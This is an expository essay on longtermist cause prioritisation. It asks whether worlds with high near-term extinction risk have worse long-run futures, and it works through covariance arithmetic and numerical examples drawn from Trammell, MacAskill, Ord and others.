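# Does a high near-term risk of human extinction mean a worse long-run future?

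## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Human extinction in the next century or so would kill everyone then alive and prevent every later generation from existing. People who compare preventing extinction with other good causes usually put a number on that second loss. They multiply the reduction in the probability of extinction by the expected value of the future, which is the average value of the ways the future might go, weighted by their probabilities. If the future is worth 100 units on average and a programme of pandemic defence cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 19%, the programme is worth one unit. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that even a tiny reduction in risk can have a high value on this method, because the future could be very long and very populous.

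The multiplication assumes that the future after an effort prevents extinction is as valuable as an average one. But an effort prevents extinction in particular circumstances, which may affect how the future goes. Suppose extinction mostly threatens when governments distrust one another and handle dangerous technology carelessly. The futures that prevention makes possible would then mostly start from distrust and carelessness, and they might go worse than average for that reason. They might also go no worse, or even better. The question is whether a high near-term risk of extinction goes along with a worse long-run future and, if it does, how much of the case for prevention remains.

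### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Near-term extinction risk, or p, is the probability that humanity dies out within about a century, for example in a pandemic that kills everyone in 2060. Greaves gives two reasons to define "extinction" carefully. First, humanity will die out eventually, if only at the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. Second, if humans slowly evolved into another intelligent and sentient species, there might be no loss from an impartial point of view. Her best definition along these lines is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

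The wider term, existential catastrophe, covers extinction and any other event that permanently destroys nearly all the value the future could have had. A totalitarian government that took over the world and never fell, or a nuclear war that left a small population at subsistence level for good, would qualify even though humanity survived. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, adds the case of a superintelligent AI that takes control, creates a future of almost no value, and keeps a few humans alive, much as humans conserve giant pandas.

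How much value an event must destroy to count as a catastrophe is partly a matter of choice. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, uses a scale on which 100% is the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go. They define a catastrophe as an event that makes it almost certain that the future will be within 0.1 percentage points of zero. They admit that this threshold is awkward, because some AI takeovers count as catastrophes while others only lead to a poor future.

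Most such scales set the value of extinction at zero, which is also a simplification. MacAskill and Trammell stipulate this value for the loss of all Earth-originating life. If only humans died, they think it more likely than not that some other species would eventually build a civilisation, which makes a pandemic that spares other animals less bad than it looks. Greaves points out that the badness of extinction also depends on one's moral theory. The claim that extinction is bad follows easily from totalism, on which a state of affairs is as good as the sum of the welfare in it, but much less easily from views that give suffering far more weight than happiness.

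### Possible worlds and saved worlds

Nobody knows how dangerous the present century is or what sort of civilisation would come out of it. We can represent this uncertainty as a range of possible worlds, each a complete way things might be given what we do not know. In one, engineered viruses are easy to make and states cannot agree on controls. In another, the viruses are hard to make. Each world has an extinction risk, p, rather than a certain outcome, because humanity could survive by luck even in a dangerous world. Each also has a conditional value, V, which is how good the long-run future would be in that world if humanity avoided extinction.

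In a made-up example that uses these terms, two worlds are equally likely. A good long-run future is worth 100 and a bad one is worth nothing.

| Possible world | Extinction risk p | Chance of a bad future if extinction is avoided | Conditional value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5% | 30% | 70 |
| Turbulent | 35% | 60% | 40 |

The average risk is 20% and the average conditional value is 55. Now suppose an effort removes a tenth of the risk in each world, half a percentage point in the calm one and three and a half points in the turbulent one. A saved world is a possible world in which extinction would have happened but for the effort, for instance one where a stockpile of protective equipment stops a pandemic that would have killed everyone. Here the odds are seven to one that a saved world is turbulent. Its average value is therefore about 44, and anyone who used the figure of 55 would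 overstate the worth of the effort by about a quarter. (In general the error depends on the covariance of p and V, a measure of how far the two move together.)

MacAskill and Trammell write the usual calculation of the future's value as roughly S times F. S, for surviving, is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century, and F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we do. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, illustrates this with S at 80% and F at 10%, and says that survival odds above 80% and flourishing below 10% are close to his own views. With S at 80% and F at 10%, raising S by one percentage point adds 0.1% of the value of the best feasible future. That holds only if F is also 10% in the worlds that would otherwise have ended in catastrophe.

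### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Dangerous worlds have worse futures" can mean at least four things:

1. Across possible worlds, higher extinction risk tends to go with worse long-run outcomes.
2. The chance of a bad long-run outcome is strictly proportional to extinction risk.
3. A world with high extinction risk in this century also has high risk in later ones.
4. The act of preventing extinction itself makes the future worse.

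The question proper consists of the correlation claim and the much stronger proportionality claim. The two-world example has a correlation without proportionality, because p is seven times as high in the turbulent world while the chance of a bad future is only twice as high. Strict proportionality would mean that a world with no extinction risk had no chance of a bad future, although a permanent tyranny could surely arise there. And if the chance of a bad future were always three times p, it would reach certainty at an extinction risk of one in three, so proportionality could not hold in more dangerous worlds. The argument against the usual calculation requires only a correlation, which is enough to make saved worlds worse than average, provided that the effort prevents more extinctions where the risk is higher.

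Persistence, the claim about later centuries, is a special case of the correlation, because one way for the long-run future to go badly is for humanity to die out a little later. At a constant 20% risk per century, the chance of lasting ten centuries is about 11%, so preventing an extinction in such a world probably gives humanity only a few hundred more years. MacAskill and Trammell's model leaves this out by assuming that the odds of survival in later centuries are the same whatever one does now. A note in the collected essays, MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), acknowledges that this assumption overstates the value of prevention, since the worlds in which people manage to avert a catastrophe are probably worlds where catastrophe is more likely in general. The correlation could also hold without any persistence, for example if a dangerous century left behind a civilisation that was safe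 from extinction but deeply unjust.

The claim about the act of prevention is causal, and it can be true even if risk and value are unrelated. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone. Forming a strong world government would lower this century's risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and entrench authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If a future without the world government is worth 100, refusing it gives 99% of 100, or 99, and accepting it gives 95, so accepting it is the worse choice even though it removes the extinction risk.

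In practice the causal effect and the correlation are hard to tell apart from averages alone. *Beyond Existential Risk* splits the value of an action x into two parts:

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

Pₓ is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if one takes the action, and Kₓ is the expected value of the future if one takes the action and no catastrophe happens. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for a baseline in which one wastes the time or money. The left-hand part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, which for the world government is 1% of 100, or +1. The right-hand part is the change in how good the future is if no catastrophe happens, which here is −5, so the total is −4.

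That right-hand part is the damage or benefit the action causes in this case, but it need not be when we apply the same kind of split to extinction. In the two-world example, before any effort to reduce the risk, the calm world survives 95% of the time and the turbulent one 65% of the time, so the average future among survivors is worth about 57.8. Removing all the risk lowers that average to 55 because the survivors now include more turbulent worlds, even though neither world has become worse. In the formula, this appears as a loss of about 2.8 in the quality of the future. A fall in the average value of surviving futures is therefore weak evidence that prevention does harm.

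### Maxipok

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk should be the overriding priority for a utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare and is neutral about risk. He also proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which says that anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without existential catastrophe.

Maxipok depends on the assumption about saved worlds in two ways. First, people often apply the rule by looking for ways to prevent extinction, as though each extinction prevented were an OK outcome gained. In the two-world example, where a bad future is worth nothing and so counts as an existential catastrophe, removing a percentage point of extinction risk raises the probability of an OK outcome by 0.7 percentage points in the calm world and 0.4 in the turbulent one. Strictly speaking, equating prevented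 extinctions with OK outcomes misapplies Maxipok, which concerns all existential catastrophes, including those that come after a narrow escape. Second, the rule itself counts all OK outcomes equally, so it will mislead if those in dangerous worlds are systematically less good than those in safe ones.

Bostrom has a reply to the internal problem. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this sharp division Dichotomy and rejects it, partly because a permanent world dictator could produce a society of almost any quality, depending on what the dictator wanted. If Dichotomy were true, all OK outcomes would be about equally good, and someone following Maxipok could safely ignore the differences among them. But it would still be wrong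 to count preventing extinction in a turbulent world as a full OK outcome, because Dichotomy leaves open how likely such a world is to have a very good future.

### How large the near-term risk is

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026) quotes this estimate in *The problem with P(doom)* and is suspicious of the practice of making up such numbers.

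Larger panels give lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 10% chance that some global catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 5% chance that AI would cause one. Extinction is far more extreme than the death of one person in ten, so the panel's estimates are well below Hubinger's even before allowing for the much longer period they cover. In an older tournament, held in 2022, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median "superforecaster", someone with a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave 1%, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

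These numbers may deserve little trust. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay reposted in 2026, argues that no validated model or method supports estimates of existential risk from AI. That is a fair objection to treating 10% as a measurement, but if anything the uncertainty makes the present question more relevant. If p were 5% in every possible world, it could not be correlated with anything. The link between risk and outcome matters because people are unsure whether they live in a world where the risk is 1% or 30%, and those worlds may differ in other ways too.

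### The main views

Trammell, and MacAskill following him, hold that a world in need of saving is probably badly coordinated or badly run in other respects too, so preventing extinction is worth less than the usual calculation implies. One objection is that the long-run future depends mostly on things unrelated to this century's dangers. Another is that the same cause sometimes raises both the danger and the chance of a very good future. For example, unexpectedly efficient AI algorithms would make both an AI takeover and a very rich future more likely. Another view is that saving the world is worth little if high risk continues for century after century, but a great deal if the present is a "time of perils" that soon gives way to lasting safety. A more pessimistic view is that dangerous worlds are also more likely to produce futures worse than extinction, so saving them could do harm. The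 answer may also vary with the hazard, since an asteroid threatens well-run and badly run worlds alike, while a nuclear war is more likely in a world already prone to conflict.

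## How a link between risk and outcome changes the value of prevention

Under each of these views, the value of prevention follows from simple arithmetic. It depends on how strongly risk and outcome are linked and on how an effort spreads its reduction in risk across possible worlds.

### From one future to many

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws humanity's future as a curve of value over time, where the area under the curve is the total value. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the dangers of our time and that some effort raises it to 81%. The expected value of the future then rises by a factor of 81/80, or 1.25%, whatever the shape of the curve.

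This is the usual calculation, and it is correct if there is only one curve, because a single fixed future cannot be better in safe worlds and worse in dangerous ones. Ord says that a full account would have to allow for uncertainty over trajectories. An online post, *Formalizing Extinction Risk Reduction vs. Longtermism*, also treats survival and the value of the future as separate factors. The post assumes that reducing the risk does not change that value, but acknowledges in a footnote that this is "obviously not true".

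To bring the uncertainty in, take one possible world with extinction risk p and conditional value V. Humanity survives with probability 1 − p, and the future is then worth V. Otherwise it is worth nothing. So the expected value of the future in that world is (1 − p)V. If an effort lowers the risk by an amount r, the expected value rises to (1 − p + r)V, which is a gain of rV. The value of the effort is the probability-weighted average of these gains over all possible worlds. Writing E[ ] for that average,

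gain = E[rV]

A proportional reduction removes the same fraction d of the risk everywhere. Then r is dp, and the gain is d × E[pV]. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

gain from a proportional reduction = d × (E[p] × E[V] + Cov(p, V))

The usual calculation keeps the first term in the brackets, E[p] × E[V], and drops the covariance. When worlds with above-average risk tend to have below-average futures, the covariance is negative and the usual calculation overestimates the value of prevention. For the calm and turbulent worlds described earlier, the first term is 20% of 55, or 11, and the covariance is −2.25, so the two sum to 8.75. Removing a tenth of the risk is therefore worth 0.875, while the usual calculation gives 1.1.

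An equal reduction takes the same number of percentage points, e, off the risk in every world. Since e does not vary, it comes outside the average:

gain from an equal reduction = e × E[V]

If an intervention lowers extinction risk by the same absolute amount in every world, it is as likely to prevent extinction in a safe world as in an equally likely dangerous one. The worlds it saves are therefore a representative sample of all worlds. Because the reduction in risk does not covary with the value of the future, the value of prevention needs no discount, however strong the link between risk and outcome.

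For any other pattern of reduction, the gain is E[r] × E[V] + Cov(r, V), where r is the reduction in risk and V is the future's value. The link between risk and outcome therefore matters only to the extent that efforts remove more risk in worlds where risk is higher. Trammell (2018) drew attention to the general point in *Which World Gets Saved*, and reported that neither MacAskill nor Ord had thought of it before. One reader compared it to mission hedging, which means investing so that the money arrives in the worlds where it will do the most good for one's cause. Trammell agreed that efforts to reduce risk are likewise better "investments" if they succeed in the more valuable worlds.

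The derivation assumes that the act of prevention does not itself change V, whereas forming the world government in the earlier example did.

Vasco Grilo raises a broader doubt in a comment on OscarD's *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* (2024). He argues that preventing extinction makes near-worthless futures less likely but need not make extremely valuable ones much more likely, because the probability might move mostly to futures only slightly better than extinction. If a pen disappears from a desk for ten minutes, he says, it is probably still in the house, and it would be silly to treat every place light could have reached in that time as equally likely. OscarD replies that the natural assumption is that the probability spreads evenly over all the other futures, and that anyone who thinks otherwise needs an argument for the particular case.

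OscarD seems to be right. Grilo's analogy requires that one future can easily be changed into another of similar value, just as a pen can easily be moved to a nearby place. But if a vaccine stops a pandemic in a world with a 2% risk of extinction, the world gets roughly the future it already had a 98% chance of getting, which may be excellent. Grilo's conclusion would hold if another disaster usually caused human extinction soon afterwards, but V already accounts for whether risk persists.

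### The well-run and badly-run states

In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Trammell give a numerical example in which the world is equally likely to be in either of two states. Their factor F represents flourishing.

| State | Risk of existential catastrophe | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run | 2% | 19% |
| Badly-run | 38% | 1% |
| Average | 20% | 10% |

The risk here includes all existential catastrophes, not only extinction, but the arithmetic is the same because any of them would leave the future with a value near zero.

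Of 1,000 possible worlds, 500 are well-run and 500 are badly-run. Without any effort, a catastrophe would happen in 10 of the well-run worlds and 190 of the badly-run ones. If an effort prevents all 200 catastrophes, 190 of the saved worlds are badly-run, so someone who learns only that the effort prevented a catastrophe should be 95% confident of living in the badly-run state. Average Flourishing in the saved worlds is 95% of 1% plus 5% of 19%, or 1.9%. The usual calculation would have used 10%, so the effort is worth about a fifth of what it seemed.

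The formula gives the same answer. E[p] × E[V] is 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. Adding the covariance of −0.0162 gives 0.0038, and dividing that by the average risk of 0.2 gives 0.019.

The comparison figure of 10% is open to a small correction. It averages over the two states before anyone knows whether humanity survives, whereas MacAskill and Trammell define F as the value of the future *given* survival. Of the 800 worlds that survive without help, 490 are well-run and 310 are badly-run, and their average Flourishing is 12.0%. Anyone who multiplies S by F as they define it would therefore value an extra point of survival at 12.0% of the best feasible future per world saved, and the discount is 6.3 rather than 5.3. (The three figures fit together. The 10% is a mixture of 12.0% for the four-fifths of worlds that survive anyway and 1.9% for the fifth that need saving.)

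MacAskill and Trammell also measure the future of the saved worlds against a fixed standard, which is the best feasible future as judged before learning how well the world is run. Otherwise, someone who discovered that they live in a badly run world might lower their estimate of the best feasible future. The same poor future would then be a larger percentage of that estimate, and part of the discount would disappear although nothing had improved.

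### Four ways to remove one percentage point

The fivefold discount depends on a detail in how MacAskill and Trammell apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. They set the probability of a prevented catastrophe in each state equal to the risk in that state. In other words, they assume a proportional reduction. Other patterns give very different results, even when each of them lowers the average risk by exactly one percentage point, from 20% to 19%:

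| Where the effort removes risk | Risk in well-run state | Risk in badly-run state | Share of saved worlds that are badly-run | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run state only | 2% to 0% | stays at 38% | 0% | 0.0019 |
| Equally in both | 2% to 1% | 38% to 37% | 50% | 0.001 |
| Proportionally | 2% to 1.9% | 38% to 36.1% | 95% | 0.00019 |
| Badly-run state only | stays at 2% | 38% to 36% | 100% | 0.0001 |

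Gains are given as fractions of the value of the best feasible future. The usual calculation gives 0.001 in every row. This is correct for the equal reduction, about five times too high for the proportional reduction, and too low by almost half for an effort that works only in the well-run state. The gain in the top row is nineteen times the gain in the bottom row.

People don't know which state is the real one, so they can't choose to reduce risk in only one of them, but they can choose methods that would work better in one than in the other. A treaty that only competent governments would keep helps mostly if the world is well-run, while a stockpile of protective equipment might work almost regardless of how well the world is run.

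The prevention in the top row also eliminates all the risk in the well-run state. Eliminating all the risk in the badly-run state would gain the same 0.0019, because that state has nineteen times as many catastrophes to prevent and each saved future is worth a nineteenth as much. Half of the possible gain from prevention in this example is therefore in the badly-run state, but achieving it requires preventing nineteen times as many catastrophes.

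*The expected value of the long-term future* (Adamczewski 2017; later manuscript under the name Thomas Sittler) follows unpublished work by Ord in arguing that proportional reductions are the most realistic pattern. Removing a percentage point of risk becomes much harder when few points remain, so it is more plausible that an effort removes some fraction of whatever risk there is. For example, a system that detects and stops one in ten lethal outbreaks prevents more extinctions in worlds that have more outbreaks.

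In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad calls the two patterns relative and absolute reduction, and objects that cutting a risk from 20% to 10% may be harder than cutting it from 2% to 1%, although both halve it. If so, a given effort removes a smaller fraction of the risk in dangerous worlds. Badly run worlds might also carry out their safety measures badly. Both considerations move the true pattern from strictly proportional reduction towards equal reduction, which makes the discount smaller. The discount would disappear only if the effort removed no more percentage points of risk from the badly run state than from the well-run one. In this example, that means removing a fraction of the risk one-nineteenth as large.

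### How large the discount is likely to be

The fivefold figure comes from invented numbers, and we can see how much it depends on them by writing the formula another way. For a proportional reduction,

average V in saved worlds ÷ average V in all worlds = 1 + correlation × (spread of p ÷ average p) × (spread of V ÷ average V)

where the spread is the standard deviation and the correlation runs from −1 to +1. In the two-state example, the risk has a spread of 18 points around an average of 20, and Flourishing has a spread of 9 points around an average of 10. Both ratios are 0.9. With only two states the correlation is exactly −1, because the riskier state always has the worse future. The result is 1 − 0.81, or 0.19.

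A perfect correlation is a very strong assumption. Suppose instead that 65% of the high-risk worlds have Flourishing of 1% and the other 35% have 19%, with the proportions reversed for the low-risk worlds. The correlation between risk and Flourishing is then −0.3, and saved worlds have an average Flourishing of about 7.6%. The discount shrinks from a factor of five to a factor of 1.3, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in any such estimate.

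Even a weak correlation can matter a lot if futures differ enormously in value. If most futures are mediocre and a few are thousands of times better, the spread of V can be many times its average. The average value of the saved worlds then depends almost entirely on how often the few excellent futures occur in dangerous worlds. A positive correlation would raise the value of prevention instead of discounting it.

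The discount also depends on the assumption that extinction is worth exactly zero. Ord argues that this assumption is fairly harmless, because if a catastrophe left behind a tenth of the future's value, the gain from preventing it would be only 10% smaller. That is true when there is only one possible future, but not in the two-state example. Suppose a catastrophe there leaves a future worth 1% of the best feasible one, perhaps because another species would eventually build a civilisation. This is a tenth of the average future's value, as in Ord's case, but it equals the value of a badly-run world's future, so saving a badly-run world gains nothing. The average gain per saved world falls from 1.9% to 0.9%, a loss of more than half. The usual calculation would put the gain at 9%, so the discount doubles to a factor of ten.

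### If bad futures were strictly proportional to risk

Strict proportionality cannot be literally true, for the reasons given earlier, but it makes a useful test case because a single number then sets the strength of the link. Suppose that if humanity survives, the future is bad with probability kp and good otherwise. With k at 1, a world with a 20% risk of extinction also has a 20% chance of a bad future if it survives. With k at 2, the chance is 40%. Let a good future be worth +1, a bad one −1, and extinction 0 as before. Then

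V = (1 − kp) × 1 + kp × (−1) = 1 − 2kp

Keep two equally likely worlds with risks of 2% and 38%, and consider a proportional reduction.

| k | V where risk is 2% | V where risk is 38% | Average V | Average V in saved worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.8 | 0.638 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.276 |
| 2 | 0.92 | −0.52 | 0.2 | −0.448 |

When k is 1, prevention is still worthwhile but worth less than half of what the usual calculation gives, and when k is 2 it is harmful. The average future when k is 2 is still good, at 0.2, but the average future of the worlds that prevention saves is worse than extinction, because 95% of those worlds have a risk of 38%, and more than three-quarters of that group go on to a bad future. Removing a tenth of the risk in both worlds would lower the expected value of the future by about 0.009, although the usual calculation gives a gain of 0.004.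 Reducing the risk by two percentage points in each world would lower the average risk by the same amount, but it would raise the expected value by 0.004.

So a person can believe without contradiction that the future is good on average and that a proportional reduction in extinction risk makes things worse. In this example, both are true when k is between about 1.4 and 2.5. Above 2.5, the average future is also bad.

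Prevention can be harmful only if bad futures are worse than extinction. If they were worthless, V would be 1 − kp, which never falls below zero, so the link could make prevention less valuable but not harmful. The figures also count only the long-run future and leave out the deaths of everyone alive at the time of the catastrophe, which most people would think reason enough to prevent it.

### Why uncertainty about the risk matters as well as its level

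Now imagine someone who knows p exactly. For this person there is no covariance, and the usual calculation is correct so long as it uses the V that belongs to that p. Under strict proportionality, removing a fraction d of the risk gains

d × p(1 − 2kp)

As p rises, removing a fixed share of the risk prevents more extinctions, which raises the gain, but the futures it makes possible get worse, which lowers the gain. With k at 1, removing a tenth of the risk gains 0.008 when the risk is 10%, 0.0125 at 25%, 0.008 at 40%, and nothing at 50%. In general, the gain is highest at p = 1/(4k) and reaches zero at twice that level. With k at 2, it peaks at a risk of 12.5%, and prevention does harm beyond 25%. The gain from an equal reduction is e × (1 − 2kp), which falls steadily as p rises because the number of extinctions prevented does not depend on p.

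In the comments on OscarD's essay, Nathan Barnard argued that a high extinction risk is not in itself a reason to give prevention more priority, because it also means that the future is worth less. He said people should look for risks that are easy to reduce. OscarD replied that a very low risk is surely less urgent, and that bigger risks are usually easier to work on. In the model of strict proportionality, OscarD is right when the risk is low and Barnard is right when it is high.

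The second effect comes from not knowing p. If k is again 2 and three people all put the average risk at 20%, the average future is worth 0.2 for each of them.

| Belief about p | Average risk in saved worlds | Average V in saved worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 20% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Equally likely 10% or 30% | 25% | 0 |
| Equally likely 2% or 38% | 36.2% | −0.448 |

The first person should consider a proportional reduction valuable, the second worthless and the third harmful. They agree about the average risk and the strength of the link, and differ only in how unsure they are.

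Worlds saved by a proportional reduction in extinction risk tend to be riskier than average for the same reason that students tend to be in large classes. If a college has one class of 38 students and one of 2, the average class has 20 students, but 38 of the 40 students are in the large one, so the average student is in a class of about 36. Similarly, most of the extinctions that a proportional reduction prevents would have happened in the riskiest worlds. The average risk in saved worlds equals the average of the risk p across all worlds plus the variance of p divided by that average. The more widely p varies, the riskier the typical saved world is compared with the typical world and, if the link between risk and outcome holds, the worse its future.

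A single figure for extinction risk therefore leaves out important information about the forecaster's uncertainty. A forecaster who says 20% might be confident that the chance is about 20%, or might be torn between thinking the danger is exaggerated and thinking it is overwhelming. This difference doesn't affect the usual calculation, but it can reverse the conclusion about the value of prevention if the level of risk is linked to how well the long-run future goes.

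The link also makes it more useful to learn about the risk before acting. In the last row of the table, somebody who learned that p was 2% would have good reason to reduce it, because a saved future there is worth 0.92. Reducing the risk does harm only if p has its other possible value.

### The same problem in a more detailed model

So far a single number, V, has stood for everything about the long-run future. Adamczewski's model takes it apart. He wanted to replace what he calls, after Ord, the trivial model, in which the expected value of the future is (1 − R) × A, where R is the total risk of extinction and A is the value of humanity reaching its full potential. That model gives no credit for a civilisation that lasts a thousand centuries and then dies out. It also tempts people to use this century's risk for R, which covers all centuries. His replacement adds up the value of each future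 period:

V = sum over all periods t of P(t) × N(t) × Q(t)

In this formula, V is the expected value of the whole future, accounting for the risk of extinction. P(t) is the probability that humanity survives until period t. N(t) is the expected number of beings who matter morally at that time, and Q(t) is the average value of their lives, both assuming humanity survives until then.

Multiplying the three together requires two independence assumptions. One is that the population at any time before extinction does not depend on how soon extinction comes. The other is that, across possible worlds, population size is independent of how good the lives in that population are.

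Adamczewski writes that it is obviously unrealistic to treat population and risk as completely independent, though he finds this plausible as an approximation except in one case. If humanity settles many star systems, a local disaster no longer threatens everyone, so very large populations go with very low risk and the future is worth more than the model implies. He also questions the assumption that population and quality of life are independent, since advanced technology probably increases population and may well increase quality of life.

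Multiplying the averages of two linked quantities can produce a large error. If two worlds are equally likely, and population and quality of life are both 1 in one world and both 9 in the other, the product of the averages is 5 × 5, or 25, but the true average of population times quality of life is 41. If the larger population has the lower quality of life instead, the true average is 9.

Neither of his examples concerns a link between extinction risk and the quality of the future, but the second assumption, taken strictly, rules out such a link. In his model the population drops to zero when humanity dies out, so worlds with a higher risk have a lower expected population. If lives in those worlds would also have been worse, population and quality are not independent. When he calculates the gain from reducing this century's risk, he lets P(t) rise and holds N(t) and Q(t) fixed. This assumes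 that the people who exist because of prevention have lives as good, on average, as those of people in worlds that would have survived anyway. In MacAskill and Trammell's example, that amounts to valuing saved worlds at 12.0% when their true average is 1.9%.

Splitting V into parts also shows how two modest links can combine into a strong one. If the risks are again 2% and 38%, and people in the safer world would have lives three times as good, the value of a proportional reduction in risk is discounted by a factor of 1.8. If the safer world would also have three times as many people, its future would be nine times as valuable and the discount would grow to a factor of 3.6.

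Adamczewski expected that a model without the independence assumptions would be too complex for neat formulas and would need a computer simulation. Someone would still have to estimate how strongly risk, population and quality of life are correlated, which requires reasons for thinking that dangerous worlds have worse or better futures.

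## The view that dangerous worlds are worse worlds to save

Whatever makes a world likely to destroy itself probably makes it bad at other things too, and this is the simplest reason to expect a poor future from a dangerous world. Philip Trammell made a version of this argument in *Which World Gets Saved* (November 2018). He started from Bostrom's calculation that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. Critics of such calculations usually replied that the future might contain more pain than pleasure, or that the money would do more good if spent on improving the future. Trammell's objection depends on neither claim. Even someone who is sure that the future is very good on average can overestimate the value of prevention, because the worlds that prevention saves may be worse than average.

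### What a successful effort implies

Suppose a campaign to reduce nuclear arsenals is the only reason that humanity survives this century. Then without the campaign, a nuclear war would have killed everyone. Such wars are more likely in some possible worlds than in others, for instance where leaders are quick to escalate. So if the campaign saved us, we probably live in a world more prone to nuclear annihilation than we would otherwise have thought. Trammell, explaining the point to a reader in the comments, adds that this "doesn't bode well for the future".

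A donor deciding whether to fund the campaign has to ask what the worlds it would save are like, whether or not anyone ever learns that it prevented extinction.

The puzzled reader asked whether Trammell meant something like a civilisation narrowly surviving a pandemic and then falling into permanent chaos. Trammell compared this to stocking bunkers with canned beans. Bunkers save humanity only after bombs have destroyed most of the world, so the survivors can't expect much of a future. He accepted this as an extreme case of his point, but not the most general one. In the bunker case, the war itself ruins the future. If a campaign prevents the war, the only reason to expect a worse future is that such a war was likely in that world.

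The inference that lowers the value of prevention can also change which kind of prevention is best. Another reader applied it to bioterrorism. If spending on defence against engineered viruses does prevent an extinction, the world probably contains more people than we had assumed who want to cause massive harm and are able to, and they could turn to other weapons. The reader concluded that in such a world it may be better to work on methods that help against any would-be mass killer, whatever the technology, than on defences specific to current biological techniques.

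Doubting the threat does little to block this inference. A third reader cited the psychologist Steven Pinker's observation that very few people have committed terrorism on their own, although it is easy to do. Suppose we therefore give only a 10% chance to the hypothesis that many capable people want to kill everyone, and that the risk of extinction from bioterrorism is 20% if they do and 0.5% if they don't. If we reduced the risk by the same proportion in both cases, about 82% of the worlds we saved would still be ones where many capable people want to kill everyone.

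### War as a fuse

Trammell's main example in *Which World Gets Saved* concerns human nature. On the peaceful-psychology hypothesis, violence will keep declining until humanity is at peace for good. On the violent-psychology hypothesis, some impulsiveness and anger will remain however favourable the conditions, and will keep causing fights, mass torture and world wars. He later explained that the hypotheses differ over whether there is a level below which violence cannot fall. If there is such a level, the best humanity can manage might be one world war per century.

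A species that can't stop fighting is more likely to wipe itself out with nuclear weapons, and if it survives, its future will contain more war and cruelty. An asteroid is equally likely to hit under either hypothesis. Deflecting asteroids therefore saves a representative mixture of worlds, while groups like the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that works to reduce nuclear danger, disproportionately save violent ones. Some invented numbers illustrate the difference this could make:

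| Hypothesis | Probability | Value of the future | Extinction risk from asteroids | Extinction risk from nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful psychology | 70% | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| Violent psychology | 30% | 10 | 1% | 20% |

The future is worth 73 on average, so removing the one percentage point of asteroid risk gains 0.73. A proportional reduction that takes one percentage point off the average nuclear risk gains only 0.19, about a quarter as much, because nine-tenths of the worlds it saves are violent. Removing all the nuclear risk still gains more than removing all the asteroid risk, because the average nuclear risk is nearly seven times as high, so asteroids don't necessarily deserve more attention. The gain from removing all the nuclear risk is 1.3, whereas the usual calculation would have put it at 4.9.

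In Trammell's extreme case, a future under the violent-psychology hypothesis is worse than no future. If we change its value in the table from 10 to −100, the future is still worth 40 on average and deflecting asteroids still does good, but removing all the nuclear risk lowers the expected value of the future by 5.3. Trammell compares the risk of war in such a case to a fuse, which turns off the lights before the house can burn. One reader recalled a somewhat similar idea from the risk researcher Seth Baum, that if civilisation would recover quickly from a catastrophe, it might be better for a violent civilisation to destroy itself before it develops weapons that could kill everyone.

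The argument doesn't depend on the fuse, the most memorable part of the post, because both futures in the original table are better than extinction.

### From violence to general disorder

In their 2025 essay, MacAskill and Trammell base the argument on the general state of the world rather than on human nature. They argue that if somebody had to avert a catastrophe, existential risk was probably high, and the world is probably "a shambles in other ways, too" and not on course for a truly flourishing future. Their two-state example, with its roughly fivefold discount, illustrates this version of the argument.

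The 2025 version is easier to accept than the 2018 example in one respect, because it doesn't require human nature to limit peace, only that a badly run civilisation will probably fall far short of what it could have achieved. It is harder to accept in another, because it needs a separate reason to think that the disorder would last. A badly run world might be well run fifty years later, whereas the floor on human violence in the 2018 example would last as long as human nature did.

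MacAskill and Trammell also think that the argument counts much more against prevention than against efforts to improve the futures in which humanity survives. They see no strong reason to think that survival is less likely in worlds where someone has successfully improved the future. If dangerous worlds tend to be worse, then worse worlds also tend to be more dangerous, but in their own numbers this makes little difference. The well-run state falls 81 percentage points short of the best feasible future and the badly-run state 99 points short, so an effort that closes a fixed fraction of the gap does only slightly more in the badly-run state. If we weight the two states by how much the effort improves each, the average chance of survival is 78%, compared with 80% without this weighting. The argument counts more against prevention because the risk of catastrophe is nineteen times as high in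 the badly-run state as in the well-run one, while the room for improvement is nearly the same in both.

### Why the same worlds might be both dangerous and worse

MacAskill and Trammell don't specify the "other ways" in which a dangerous world would be a shambles. Writers on related subjects have described several conditions that could both raise the risk of extinction and spoil the future of a civilisation that survived.

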